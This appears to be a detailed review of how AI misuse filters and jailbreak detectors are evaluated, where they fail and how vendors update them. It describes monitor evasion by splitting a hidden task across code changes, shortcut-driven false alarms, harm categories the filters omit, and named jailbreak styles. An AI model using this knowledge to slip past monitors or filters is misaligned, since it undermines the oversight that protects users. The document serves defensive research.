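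Giving a monitor more history isn't always enough for it to detect a task that has been split into pieces. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment in which a coding agent spread a hidden task over several proposed changes to a program. Monitors that only received more of the history failed to detect the task, but one that kept a running record of suspicious signs detected it. The same survey of earlier work reports that mixing unrelated harmless tasks in among the pieces makes the plan harder to recognise.

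*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) warns testers that in one existing dataset, the length of a conversation was correlated with whether it counted as risky, so a detector could score well just by counting turns.

Such an attack appears in a deployed filter's logs as a series of low scores. Nobody will notice it without reading the whole conversation or checking the replies together.

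### Harms that the categories leave out

If a filter has no category for a harm, even blunt requests for it get through. Microsoft's filter, for example, has no category for theft. Rewording the request or setting a stricter threshold makes little difference in such cases.

Published test scores seldom reveal this. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that the developers of Llama Guard trained and evaluated each version on the same list of harms, first Meta's six categories and later a standard list of 13. Such a test can't measure how the filter handles harms outside the list.

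*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) tested guard models on an unfamiliar list of categories. Llama Guard 3 8B distinguished safe from unsafe text in 70.0% of cases, and in 88.2% after further training on the new categories. Before that training it hardly ever named the right category, partly because its own list uses different names. According to the study, adding a new category to an existing guard model can also make it worse at the old ones (catastrophic forgetting). A vendor that fixes one gap therefore has to retest all the other categories.

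Describing a new harm in a guard model's instructions may not be enough to avoid retraining. *SafeVision* (2025) tested this approach with image filters on eight categories absent from its training data, including gambling, alcohol and cults. Each model received a written policy and four text examples. Two general-purpose models performed well, but two specialised guards, LLaVAGuard and Llama Guard 3, did poorly. Training on one fixed list of categories seems to have made these guards worse at following a different list, even when the prompt included it.

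### Why a filter may block whatever is unfamiliar

A classifier has to score every text, including texts unlike anything in its training data. The score for an unfamiliar text depends on which features it shares with the training data. If most of the instructions and technical terms in that data came from attacks, a harmless text full of instructions will score like an attack.

Akhi ran a detector from the company deepset on the same test prompts. It caught every attack, including those withheld from Akhi's own classifier, but this is weak evidence of robustness to new attacks because it also flagged 332 of the 418 harmless prompts. Its accuracy was 73.0%, compared with 66.0% for a rule that flags everything.

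Fomin found the same behaviour on other data, where deepset's detector caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. ProtectAI's detector flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught only 8% of indirect injections. Both detectors were built on DeBERTa-v3-base, so the difference probably comes mostly from the training data.

Individual words can trigger false alarms. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several guard models on harmless prompts that contained words common in injections. IBM's Granite model flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. General-purpose models used as judges can also react to surface cues. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether an agent's next step was safe. It blocked 74% of the safe steps that contained a certain marker and 0.4% of those that didn't. The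 two groups also differed in other ways, but editing only such cues changed Haiku's decisions too.

Changing the threshold doesn't necessarily help. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) trained three detectors and tested them on harmless prompts about security topics. It found no threshold for any of them that kept false positives on these prompts at or below 10% while maintaining good overall detection. Unfamiliar subject matter could also make a detector miss more attacks or flag more harmless prompts. One detector caught only 43.5% of attacks in text about code, though it was nearly perfect elsewhere. Another caught as many attacks as before in legal text but flagged a quarter of the harmless prompts.

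Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data, the obvious repair, can make a filter much worse at detecting attacks, as Karne shows. When Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings, its detection of indirect requests that the protected model would answer rose from 24% to 98%. But it also began to flag 16% of harmless prompts in indirect wording, because it had learned that indirect wording means harm. In another run, Karne trained it on the harmful requests in their original wording and added 1,350 harmless look-alikes from a public benchmark. Detection of the indirect requests fell to 4%, because the look-alikes were mostly indirect too and the model had learned that indirect wording means safety.

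Putting the harmful and harmless prompts through the same three wordings gave the best compromise, with 89% detection and 1.1% false positives on indirect harmless prompts. According to Karne, any style that appears under only one label becomes a shortcut. If a vendor responds to complaints about false alarms by quickly adding the wrongly flagged prompts to the training data as "safe", the next version may miss attacks written in the same style.

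### Young's comparison of public and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) tested ten open-weight guard models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 that Young wrote for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate model overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that the guards had overfitted to public benchmarks, possibly because their training data included the benchmark prompts (contamination).

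Performance does fall for some of these models, but the published gaps don't measure the fall well because they are differences in accuracy. Accuracy also counts harmless prompts that the guard correctly allowed, and the public group contained far more of those.

The exact difference has to be worked out because the study's prompt counts are inconsistent. Young names three jailbreak collections as the source of the 1,300 public prompts, but by the study's own count those collections hold only 900. The rest must be harmless conversations from a fourth collection, OpenAssistant. The rows of the dataset table add up to 1,545 prompts, 610 of them harmless, but the total line gives 1,445 and 510. The breakdown of errors by category fits the stated total of 1,445. It implies 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in the public group, and 135 harmful and 10 harmless prompts in the new group.

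On those numbers, a guard that allowed everything would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones. It would show a "generalisation gap" of nearly 32 points without detecting anything in either group.

Young also reports each model's accuracy on all harmful and all harmless prompts, which allows separate estimates of detection for new and public harmful prompts. Qwen3Guard caught 82.0% of the 935 harmful prompts, or about 767. It classified 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly. If it did as well on the ten harmless new prompts as on harmless prompts in general, nine of those 49 were harmless and 40 were harmful, so it caught 30% of the 135 harmful new prompts. The other 727 detections were among the 800 harmful public prompts, a rate of 91%. The same calculation works for the nine models for which Young gives both scores.

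| Guard model | Reported fall in accuracy (points) | Estimated detection, public prompts | Estimated detection, new prompts | Estimated fall in detection (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 91% | 30% | 61 |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 85% | 38% | 47 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 40.6 | 49% | 19% | 30 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 38.6 | 49% | 23% | 26 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 83% | 44% | 39 |
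| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 33% | 25% | 9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 22% | 19% | 3 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 9.9 | 59% | 50% | 9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 50% | 49% | 2 |

Qwen3Guard's fall grows slightly. LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point fall almost disappears, because it caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either group. With only ten harmless prompts in the new group, the assumption about them can shift these estimates by several points, but not by enough to change the overall pattern.

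Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may be the better choice where a company expects new attacks. This recommendation seems weak because, although the model caught more of the new prompts than Qwen3Guard, it also wrongly flagged 34% of the harmless prompts, against 9% for Qwen3Guard. Young didn't set the models to the same false-positive rate, so it's unclear which would catch more new attacks if both flagged harmless prompts equally often.

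Some of the errors occurred because the guard model replied to the prompt like a chatbot instead of classifying it. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did this in 11.1% of its responses and Nemotron-Safety-8B in 13.6%. A company that installs a guard model has to decide what its software does when the model returns no verdict.

Contamination is only one possible explanation for the guards that really did get worse. Another is that the new prompts are written in a different style. Most of the public attacks are blatant requests or well-known role-play scenarios, while more than half of the new ones present the request as business or academic work and avoid harmful vocabulary. Karne found that changing from direct to indirect wording cut Qwen3Guard's detection from 89% to 40%. Memorised prompts can't explain much of that drop, because at least two of the three versions of every request were newly written,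 and Qwen3Guard flagged nearly all of the blunt ones. Fomin, who knew exactly what the classifiers in that study had trained on, also found that they did worse on unfamiliar datasets, so a large gap can arise without contamination.

Some of the labels are debatable too. The prompts guards were supposed to block include a question about which household chemicals people should never mix, and a bereaved customer's plea for a late refund. A guard was arguably right to allow these. Young reports high agreement between annotators (a kappa of 0.89), so they applied the labels consistently, but the guards' developers may have had different criteria for what to block.

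Young acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination, that its 145 prompts leave a margin of error of about eight points, and that they may favour styles likely to succeed. Testing new prompts written in the style of the public benchmarks could separate the effect of contamination from that of style. If Qwen3Guard still caught about 90% of them, style would be the main cause.

The safest conclusion is that a high score on public jailbreaks doesn't predict detection of politely worded requests. It is unclear whether Young's prompts count as novel attacks. The texts were new, but people have long presented harmful requests as research, and nobody outside the companies knows whether the guards were trained on such requests.

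### A detector that aged for nine months

Young's test compares two groups of prompts at one point in time. Measuring how quickly a filter goes out of date requires attacks with dates. *JailbreaksOverTime*, published by Piet and colleagues in April 2025, provides a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023.

Most of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted reusable exploits and voted on them. The researchers recovered 188 archived copies of the site, with 76 usable exploits, and simulated which ones people would have used each day. Half of their simulated users were novices, who picked exploit i with probability

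v_i / (v_1 + … + v_m)

Here v_i is the exploit's upvotes minus downvotes on that day, and m is the number of exploits on the site. Negative totals counted as zero. The other half were experienced users, for whom the researchers replaced v_i with how fast the total was rising, so that they favoured trending exploits. Ten draws a day gave 3,000 jailbreaks. The researchers took another 900 from a collection of forum posts, after checking and relabelling it largely by hand. They gave almost every jailbreak its own harmful payload. The harmless prompts are real chatbot requests, among which the researchers found and relabelled 54 jailbreaks.

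The researchers then trained a detector, based on a small Llama model, on the first month of data and left it unchanged. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Drift, the change in attacks and ordinary requests over time, was slow here, and the detector's lowest scores for jailbreaks declined gradually over months.

The final figure of 5.5% is based on few attacks. The collection has about 390 jailbreaks a month, so the detector missed roughly 20 prompts. Many of the prompts share the same few exploits, so missing one popular exploit could noticeably raise the rate. The increase is also small compared with the failures described above, and most buyers would be satisfied with a filter that still catches 94.5% of jailbreaks after nine months.

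### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Retraining a detector on recent prompts should counteract drift, but those prompts need labels first. Each week, Piet and colleagues used the current version of their detector to label that week's prompts as jailbreaks or harmless. They treated these labels as correct and trained the next version on all the data collected so far.

At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the unchanged detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period, and the self-labelling one caught 99.7%. A detector retrained every week on correct labels for every prompt also caught 99.7%, so human labelling after the first month did not improve the detection rate on this data.

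Self-labelling works because each new jailbreak differs only a little from earlier ones. The detector scores it lower than usual, but still high enough to label it a jailbreak. Training on the example with that label raises the scores of similar prompts, so the detector can also catch the next small change. If a new attack differs too much, the detector labels it harmless, and retraining on that label makes the next version more likely to miss similar attacks.

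The method fails sooner when the detector starts with little data or the retraining is infrequent.

| First labelled data | Retraining | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at 0.3% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One month | None | 98.0% | 96.9% |
| One month | Weekly, own labels | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | None | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| One week | Weekly, own labels | 97.5% | 97.3% |
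| One week | Monthly, own labels | 96.7% | 95.6% |
| One week | Every two months, own labels | 96.3% | 95.5% |
| One week | Weekly, correct labels | 99.8% | 99.8% |

With only one week of labelled data, self-labelling made the detector slightly worse at the 1% setting than leaving it unchanged. Retraining on only the half of the prompts the detector was least certain about, to save computing power, reduced detection from 99.8% to 97.8%, again just below the unchanged detector. The paper recommends using all the data, because the confident labels keep the wrong ones from dominating the training.

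### How active monitoring finds new jailbreaks

Piet and colleagues built a second system for attacks that the detector doesn't recognise. It tests whether a prompt's exploit also works with other payloads, as a universal exploit should, regardless of what the prompt looks like.

Suppose someone gets shoplifting advice from a shop's chat assistant by using a new kind of role-play scenario. Active monitoring would then work as follows.

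1. OpenAI's moderation service checks the assistant's reply. If it finds no harm, the process stops there, which saves money because most replies are harmless.
2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, separates the exploit (the role-play scenario) from the payload (the shoplifting question). It did this correctly in 95% of the researchers' trials.
3. The system inserts ten other harmful payloads into the scenario, each from a different category of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a small model, Mistral-7B. The researchers had chosen payloads that Mistral refuses when it receives them without a jailbreak.
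4. The moderation service labels the ten replies. If they contain at least five different categories of harm, the system classifies the scenario as a jailbreak.

Counting categories of harm instead of harmful replies prevents the common mistake of treating a prompt's wrapping as reusable when it isn't. With some long prompts, Mistral answers the original question every time instead of the inserted payload. All ten replies are harmful, but they fall into one category, so the system correctly classifies the wrapping as not reusable.

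On the main dataset, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful reply, with 1% false positives, while the self-labelling detector caught 99.8% of all jailbreaks. But active monitoring did better on two kinds of machine-generated attack, AutoDAN and GCG, that were not in the training data.

| Attack | Prompts tested | Share that produced a harmful reply | Caught by self-labelling detector | Caught by active monitoring |
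| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoDAN | 1,600 | 77% | 10% | 51% |
| GCG | 1,200 | 74% | 14% | 79% |

The last two columns count only the prompts that produced a harmful reply. Active monitoring still missed about half of the AutoDAN attacks, mainly because GPT-4o-mini had difficulty separating the exploit from the payload when part of the prompt was gibberish.

Active monitoring can't replace a filter. It starts only after the model replies, so the first user of a new jailbreak gets an answer unless the application holds the reply back. It also depends on the moderation service at the start and end of its process. Some of its false positives came from harmless texts with words such as "wound" or "abuse". The researchers see it mainly as a way to alert human analysts to new attacks, so that they can add examples to the detector's training data.

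The study has limits that matter when applying its numbers today. The jailbreaks date from 2023, when people mostly copied them from websites. The researchers left out conversations that lead to harm over several messages, as well as jailbreaks written for a single payload. They also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector and didn't try to evade it. Attackers who test their prompts against a filter would probably make it go out of date faster. The study also covers only ten months, which is too short to extrapolate the rise from 0.2% to 5.5% to a filter as old as OpenAI's.

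### Gradual drift and sudden new types

A filter can go out of date over months or in a day. During gradual drift, its scores for known kinds of attack decline before it starts to miss many of them. An operator who tracks the scores can therefore retrain the filter in time, and the filter's own labels may be good enough to train on.

The first examples of a new type of attack may score like ordinary prompts, without the declining or uncertain scores that would warn the operator. Retraining the filter every week on its own labels would repeat the mistake. Somebody has to discover the attack by other means, such as checking replies, following what attackers publish, or monitoring the traffic as a whole. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) develops a statistical alarm that monitors traffic and signals when prompts from an unknown source of attacks have begun to arrive, but it doesn't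 determine whether any particular prompt is a successful jailbreak.

A new type of jailbreak also has little effect on a filter's average miss rate while it is still rare. If a filter misses 1% of familiar jailbreaks and 90% of a new type, and the new type makes up 2% of all attacks, the overall miss rate is still below 3%, even though anyone who knows the new method can usually get past the filter.

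How a new type of attack can be found depends on whether the exploit or the harm is new. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which describes a filter that the security company Sangfor runs in production, makes the same distinction. Active monitoring can catch a new exploit because the reply still contains a harm that the moderation service has a category for. If the harm itself is new, the service has no category for it and doesn't flag the reply, so the process stops at the first step and misses the attack.

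## From a new attack to an updated vendor filter

Someone first has to notice that the filter missed a new attack. The vendor then has to confirm the attack, collect examples, retrain the filter, check that nothing else broke, and release the new version. Customers may still have to switch to it. Every stage adds to the update lag, and the vendor controls most of them.

| Stage | Who controls it | What delays it |
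| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery | Vendor, customers, outside researchers | A missed attack raises no alarm |
| Confirmation | Vendor's security staff | Too few examples; for a new harm, no agreed policy |
| Data collection | Vendor's annotators, or models that write examples | Scarce real attacks, harmless look-alikes, rare languages |
| Training | Vendor's engineers | Repeated attempts |
| Regression testing | Vendor's engineers | The new version may miss old attacks or block more harmless text |
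| Release | Vendor | Review, gradual rollout, differences between regions |
| Adoption | Customer, unless updates are automatic | Fixed versions, the customer's own tests, filters that only log |

Vendors seldom publish how long these stages take. The most detailed timings come from Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and cover only the stages from confirmation to regression testing.

### Sangfor's manual and automated routes

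Sangfor used to update its filter by hand. After the company's defensive security staff (its blue team) found an attack, analysts sorted it, annotators labelled new examples, and engineers retrained the filter. They then looked at the remaining errors and labelled more examples, usually several times over. According to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, published in August 2026, this took 40 to 90 hours per threat, or a few days to a couple of weeks overall, and the team could handle only three or four new threats a month.

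Since April 2026, an automated pipeline has handled most of the update process. Staff first spend about two hours confirming a threat and packaging the evidence. Language models then write new training examples (five hours), a checking stage filters them (three hours), and the company retrains its small filter on eight H100 processors (six hours), for a total of 16 hours. Two of the six updates that the researchers describe in detail needed a corrective round of training and took 24 hours.

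The researchers estimate that the saving is roughly four fifths of the time, but their ranges allow for less, since taking 24 hours instead of 40 saves only 40%. The units are also unclear. The paper plots the manual route in wall-clock hours, but 90 wall-clock hours is under four days, not a couple of weeks. The manual figure probably leaves out nights, weekends or waiting. If so, the difference in calendar time is larger than the difference in reported hours.

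### Finding and confirming a threat

Sangfor learns of new ways to disguise harmful requests from customers, its own attack exercises, recent papers and security forums. The blue team writes a description of each one and supplies at least 30 examples. Sangfor learns of new harms mostly from customer complaints. For example, a bank might notice that the filter lets through requests for help with gambling.

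The pipeline also looks for harms that nobody has named yet. It converts each conversation x into a list of numbers φ(x) that represents its meaning, finds the ten most similar conversations x′ in the training data, and computes a novelty score:

s(x) = average of (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))) over those ten

The cosine is 1 when two conversations point in the same direction, so a high score means that the filter has trained on nothing similar. The cut-off is the 99th percentile of the scores from comparing training examples with one another, so about one ordinary conversation in a hundred would exceed it even if customers' traffic matched the training data exactly. To avoid overwhelming the staff, the system groups similar conversations and passes on only groups of at least 30 conversations.

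The 16 to 24 hours do not include the time needed to reach that minimum. If users ask for a new kind of harm ten times a day, the group needs at least three days to reach 30, and at one request a day it needs a month.

An automatic detector can also miss a new threat entirely. The researchers compared their pipeline with AdaptiveGuard, a research system that retrains its filter when a detector marks prompts as unusual. Two of Sangfor's new threats were kinds of misinformation written in ordinary prose. AdaptiveGuard's detector never flagged them, so its filter was never retrained to catch them.

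Sangfor has deliberately kept a person in charge of confirmation. Without one, attackers could send the system misleading examples and have it train on them.

### What the three agents do

After confirmation, three agents, which are programs built around language models, prepare the update.

The generation agent writes about 4,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new disguise, it works out rewriting rules from the examples and applies them to plain requests from a pool of more than 100,000. It disguises harmless requests in the same way as harmful ones. Karne's experiments with blunt and indirect wording support this precaution. For a new harm, the agent writes harmful requests and harmless ones on the same topic, such as requests for betting advice and requests for material that discourages betting.

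The validation agent discards or sends back examples with the wrong format or label. In a batch for a new disguise, it also checks that the examples cover all ten of Sangfor's harm categories. It then runs the deployed filter eight times on each remaining example and calls the example hard if the filter is wrong even once or has an average confidence of 0.8 or less. All the hard examples go into the training set. The number of easy ones depends on the filter's errors. With H hard and E easy examples under one label, the agent keeps

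H + min(r × H, E)

where r is 0.5 for the label that the filter handles better and 0.25 for the other. For gambling, 2,080 of the 4,000 examples were hard, and the agent kept 2,740 in all.

Sangfor's experiments support keeping some easy examples, since training only on hard ones lowered the filter's score on the company's metric by eight to nine points. But training on all 4,000 examples worked only slightly worse than the agent's selection for gambling and equally well for role-play. The selection mainly saves computing time, because each update retrains the filter from its base model on everything the pipeline has kept so far.

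The routing agent decides whether to deploy the result. It uses the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate:

F1 = 100 × 2 × precision × detection / (precision + detection)

| Result | Next step |
| --- | --- |
| Below 90 on the new threat | Generate new data |
| At least 95, and no earlier threat has lost more than 5 points | Deploy |
| Anything else | Corrective training, then test again |

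After two failures, the threat goes to the blue team.

A filter can meet an F1 threshold of 95 by catching 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flagging 5% of harmless ones, if half the requests in the test are harmful. In ordinary traffic, where harmful requests are rare, most of that filter's flags could be wrong, so a buyer should ask for the false-positive rate on normal requests before relying on F1.

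The stated rule on lost points applies only to threats from earlier updates. The fourth version scored 73.8 on a public moderation test from OpenAI, down from 77.8 for the third, but still went into production. The fifth version recovered most of the loss.

Between April and June 2026, the pipeline closed 14 of 15 threats. The exception was an attack in a low-resource language (one with little text available for training models), which the pipeline handed to the blue team after failing twice. The pipeline gets its data from GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1, which write poorly in such languages, so the filter had poor training data. Automation may therefore leave speakers of these languages waiting longest for filter updates, though the paper doesn't give the time the blue team took in this case. The pipeline also can't handle attacks spread over several messages, because it generates only single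 requests and single exchanges.

### Scores before and after each update

Sangfor put the original version of the filter into production on 30 March 2026. The table gives F1 scores for the six threats the researchers chose to describe, in the order the company dealt with them.

| Threat | What was new | Original filter | Just before its update | Just after | After all six updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
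| Rewriting in classical Chinese | Disguise | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about which country owns a territory | Harm | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | Harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | Harm | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | Disguise | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical symbols | Disguise | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

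Each update fixed the threat it targeted, and later updates didn't undo the fix. Earlier updates had helped little against that threat, as the scores just before each update show. For example, two updates' worth of new training data raised the gambling score only from 52.4 to 60.0, which it reached after the third update.

F1 also doesn't show whether the filter missed harmful requests or flagged harmless ones. On gambling, the original version detected only 42.58% of harmful requests and flagged 17.79% of harmless ones. The update raised detection to 98.88% and cut false positives to 1.50%. On role-play, the original's main problem was false positives. It detected 97.38% of attacks but also flagged 66.87% of harmless role-play. The update cut false positives to 1.71% and left detection almost the same, at 97.70%.

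The published rates imply that about two thirds of the role-play test items were harmful. A filter that flagged everything would have scored about 80 on that test, so the original filter's 84.1 was barely better than no discrimination. Its main fault on role-play was blocking innocent users, which fits poorly with the researchers' statement that each update addressed a threat the filter had let through.

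Corrective training can weaken a filter against attacks it hasn't been trained on, and a regression test won't detect this. The role-play round raised the filter's scores on all five threats it had been trained on, but lowered its score on mathematical symbols, which were not yet in its training, from 73.2 to 68.7.

These results come from a vendor testing its own product. Two authors work at Sangfor, the lead author did the research as an intern there, and the company selected the threats and built the main test sets. It has released those sets, so outsiders can run them on other filters, but the comparison needs care. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.9 on the territorial claims, but that harm category comes from the content rules where Sangfor's customers operate, and Meta had no reason to train for it.

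### The queue and the time before anyone noticed

How long a threat waits for attention can matter more than how long the repair takes. Had Sangfor kept the manual route, 15 threats would have arrived in two months while the team could handle six to eight, leaving seven to nine unrepaired. If a threats arrive each month and the team closes c, the backlog after t months is

(a − c) × t

and a threat that joins the end of the queue waits (a − c) × t / c months before anyone starts on it. With 7.5 arrivals a month, the wait after two months is 1.75 months if the team closes four a month and three months if it closes three. It keeps growing for as long as arrivals exceed capacity.

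The estimate is rough. The researchers describe April to June as two months, but over three full months the team could have handled nine to 12 threats, leaving three to six unhandled. The pipeline may also have found threats that the blue team alone would have missed. A team with a backlog would presumably deal with the most dangerous threats first.

Automation removes the capacity problem. Fifteen rounds of 16 to 24 hours add up to 10 to 15 days of running time, so the pipeline would have been idle for most of the two months. The researchers say the pace now depends on how quickly threats surface and how long release review takes, but they don't report either figure.

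Publication dates give some idea of what the reported hours leave out. For each of the three disguises, the researchers also tested the filter on a published attack of the same type that the pipeline had not used for training.

| Published attack | Type | First published | F1 just before the update | F1 just after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CC-BOS | Classical Chinese | February 2026 | 74.8 | 94.0 |
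| DeepInception | Role-play | November 2023 | 88.6 | 98.0 |
| LogicBreak | Mathematical symbols | May 2025 | 77.3 | 92.4 |

Sangfor made all three updates between April and June 2026. The update for classical Chinese therefore came between one and four months after publication, and the one for mathematical symbols about a year after. The pipeline accounts for a day or less of each lag. The role-play update came about two and a half years after publication, but that overstates the lag because the original filter already detected most role-play attacks.

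These tests are also the best evidence that the filter learned each technique rather than Sangfor's particular examples. The gains carried over, although two of the three results fall short of the 95 the company requires on its own tests.

### From a finished update to the customer

Retraining can change how a filter classifies text unrelated to the new attack. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025), by developers of a commercial guardrail, describes updates after release as one of their largest challenges and the checks on a new detection model as lengthy and expensive. Their system leaves the deployed version unchanged and installs the new one alongside it. The system can run the new version on real requests without acting on its results (a shadow deployment). The developers then move customers over gradually and can switch back immediately if something goes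 wrong.

Customers of Google's Model Armor can choose the "Latest" filter version, a named version, or "Stable", which is the default. According to Google Cloud's *Set the filter version*, the company promotes a version from Latest to Stable after thorough testing, steady daily use and few customer complaints, or sooner if a critical threat requires it.

Version 3, with a new model for detecting jailbreaks and prompt injection, came out on 25 May 2026. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* first announced that it would become the default on 31 August, then moved the date to 25 September at the latest. It became the default on 18 September, so customers who had never changed the setting used an older filter for 116 days while a better one was available in the same product.

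The timing of updates also varies by region. Melbourne's default changed a week later, while Seoul stayed on version 1, which dates from January 2025. An earlier upgrade reached one US region on 19 June 2025 and the EU-wide service 96 days later, on 23 September.

The pattern is repeating with version 4. On 12 November 2026, Google updated its attack filter to detect more jailbreaks, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history*. In early December the default was still version 3, so most customers who rely on the default don't have the improvement. If version 4 takes as long to become the default as version 3 did, they will get it in mid-January 2027.

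Choosing a numbered version may not freeze the filter either. Google promises that numbered versions will behave consistently, but its version history lists post-release changes to version 3 in June and July 2026 and to version 4 in November. Anyone comparing test results should record the test date as well as the version number.

Other vendors release updates faster but explain less. Lakera's *Container version* (2025) lists an improved attack-detection model on 9 October 2025 and another 13 days later. Both corrected errors Lakera had observed. Lakera credits most of the updates it has described since then to customer feedback, so customers who report missed attacks may influence the next version. In March 2026, Lakera retrained its model on "new prompt attack variants" without naming any. These notes describe containers, packages that customers can run on their own servers, and those customers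 don't benefit from an update until they install it.

CrowdStrike, another security company, doesn't require its customers to take that step. In a release note on 30 March, Lapine (2026) announced a more accurate detector of malicious prompts and told customers that they didn't need to change anything. Lapine doesn't identify any attack that the new detector catches and the old one missed.

Even an automatically released update may not block anything at first. In October 2026, Runlayer, which sells security for AI agents, deployed a model that detects users' attempts to subvert an agent's instructions. The model started in monitor mode, where it scores prompts without blocking any. This is a sensible way to find false positives before they annoy customers, but the update lag continues until the company turns on blocking.

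Microsoft says only that it regularly adds defences to Prompt Shields. Bedhiafi (2025), a volunteer moderator on Microsoft's support forum, wrote that the harm filter on the company's hosted OpenAI models has no public changelog and that Microsoft doesn't always announce updates. This is not an official statement, but if it is correct, customers can learn about unannounced changes only by testing.

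Google's September 2025 note is the most specific of these records. It lists four kinds of attack that the upgraded model detected better, including "Do Anything Now" prompts, role-play jailbreaks that users were already sharing in 2023. The earlier model presumably detected some of these prompts, so the dates do not establish a two-year lag. Calculating a lag requires knowing when an attack appeared and when the filter first detected new variants reliably, and none of the vendors publishes both dates.

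No published study seems to have run hosted moderation services against a series of dated attacks and recorded when each service began to detect them. The closest long-run measurement is *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025), which followed real users' conversations. It found that jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversations, though a simple attack can still be new, as Sangfor's gambling requests were. It also found that assistants' replies became less toxic over time, and concluded that defences are improving faster than attacks. This is mildly reassuring about what users receive, but the replies reflect the models' training as well as any filters.

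Anyone who attempts the missing study will have trouble establishing what they tested. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that none offered a complete way to connect the model name the service returns, the version in the published safety evaluation, and the content policy that applied to it.

### When the vendor hears of an attack first

The public lag can be short or zero if the person who finds an attack tells vendors before publishing it. Microsoft did this with a jailbreak it called Skeleton Key. It tested the attack on seven models from six other companies in April and May 2024. It told the affected vendors and updated Prompt Shields, then published the attack on 26 June in a notice, *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* (Russinovich, 2024).

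Between 26 and 86 days passed from testing to publication, depending on when in those two months the count starts. If the update worked, Prompt Shields customers were protected on the day the attack became public. But Microsoft gave neither the date of the update nor a detection rate, and the notice doesn't include when the other vendors responded. Microsoft both found the attack and ran the filter, which removes most of the delay in discovery and confirmation, so an outside researcher should expect a slower response.

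*Whisper Leak* (2025) shows how unevenly providers can respond to a reported flaw. The flaw is a privacy leak rather than a jailbreak, and it lets an eavesdropper learn something about a conversation from the pattern of its encrypted traffic. The researchers told 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixed it by August, and Mistral followed in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to fix it, and several never answered despite repeated reminders. The researchers waited until November to publish.

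Disclosure programmes make such delays measurable for ordinary software. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes reports of security flaws to vendors, gives them 120 days to respond and publishes the dates. *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026) sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Medians so close to the limit suggest that the deadline determines how quickly vendors release fixes. Attackers are much quicker, with a median delay of two to five days among flaws that appeared on a list of exploited vulnerabilities within 90 days of publication.

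Filters have no comparable public record. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, can speed up discovery, but the public can measure the lag only if the vendor publishes the dates of the reports and the fixes. A fix is also harder to verify than in ordinary software, because a filter that catches the reported prompt may still miss the next variant.

### Holding back a model until its filter is ready

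A vendor can also delay releasing a model until the filter is ready. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

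The pause addresses a lag that begins without any new attack. A miss rate that was acceptable for one model may be too high for a more capable successor, because each harmful request that gets through can do more damage. Anthropic withholds the successor from the public during this lag, which delays launches.

Most companies that buy moderation couldn't copy this directly because they control neither the model nor the filter. But they can postpone switching to a more capable model until they have tested the filter with it. Amodei's quoted explanation doesn't specify the standard or how far the classifiers fell short, so it gives other companies no threshold to adopt.

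## What independent tests of filters have found

Vendors publish few error rates for their filters, so buyers depend largely on tests by outsiders. Three studies each ran many filters on the same prompts and reached very different conclusions, although their measurements conflict much less. Xin and colleagues concluded that existing filters can catch nearly every published jailbreak. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, concluded that none of the five specialised products they tested was good enough for high-stakes use. Waibl and colleagues found that the best choice depends on the task.

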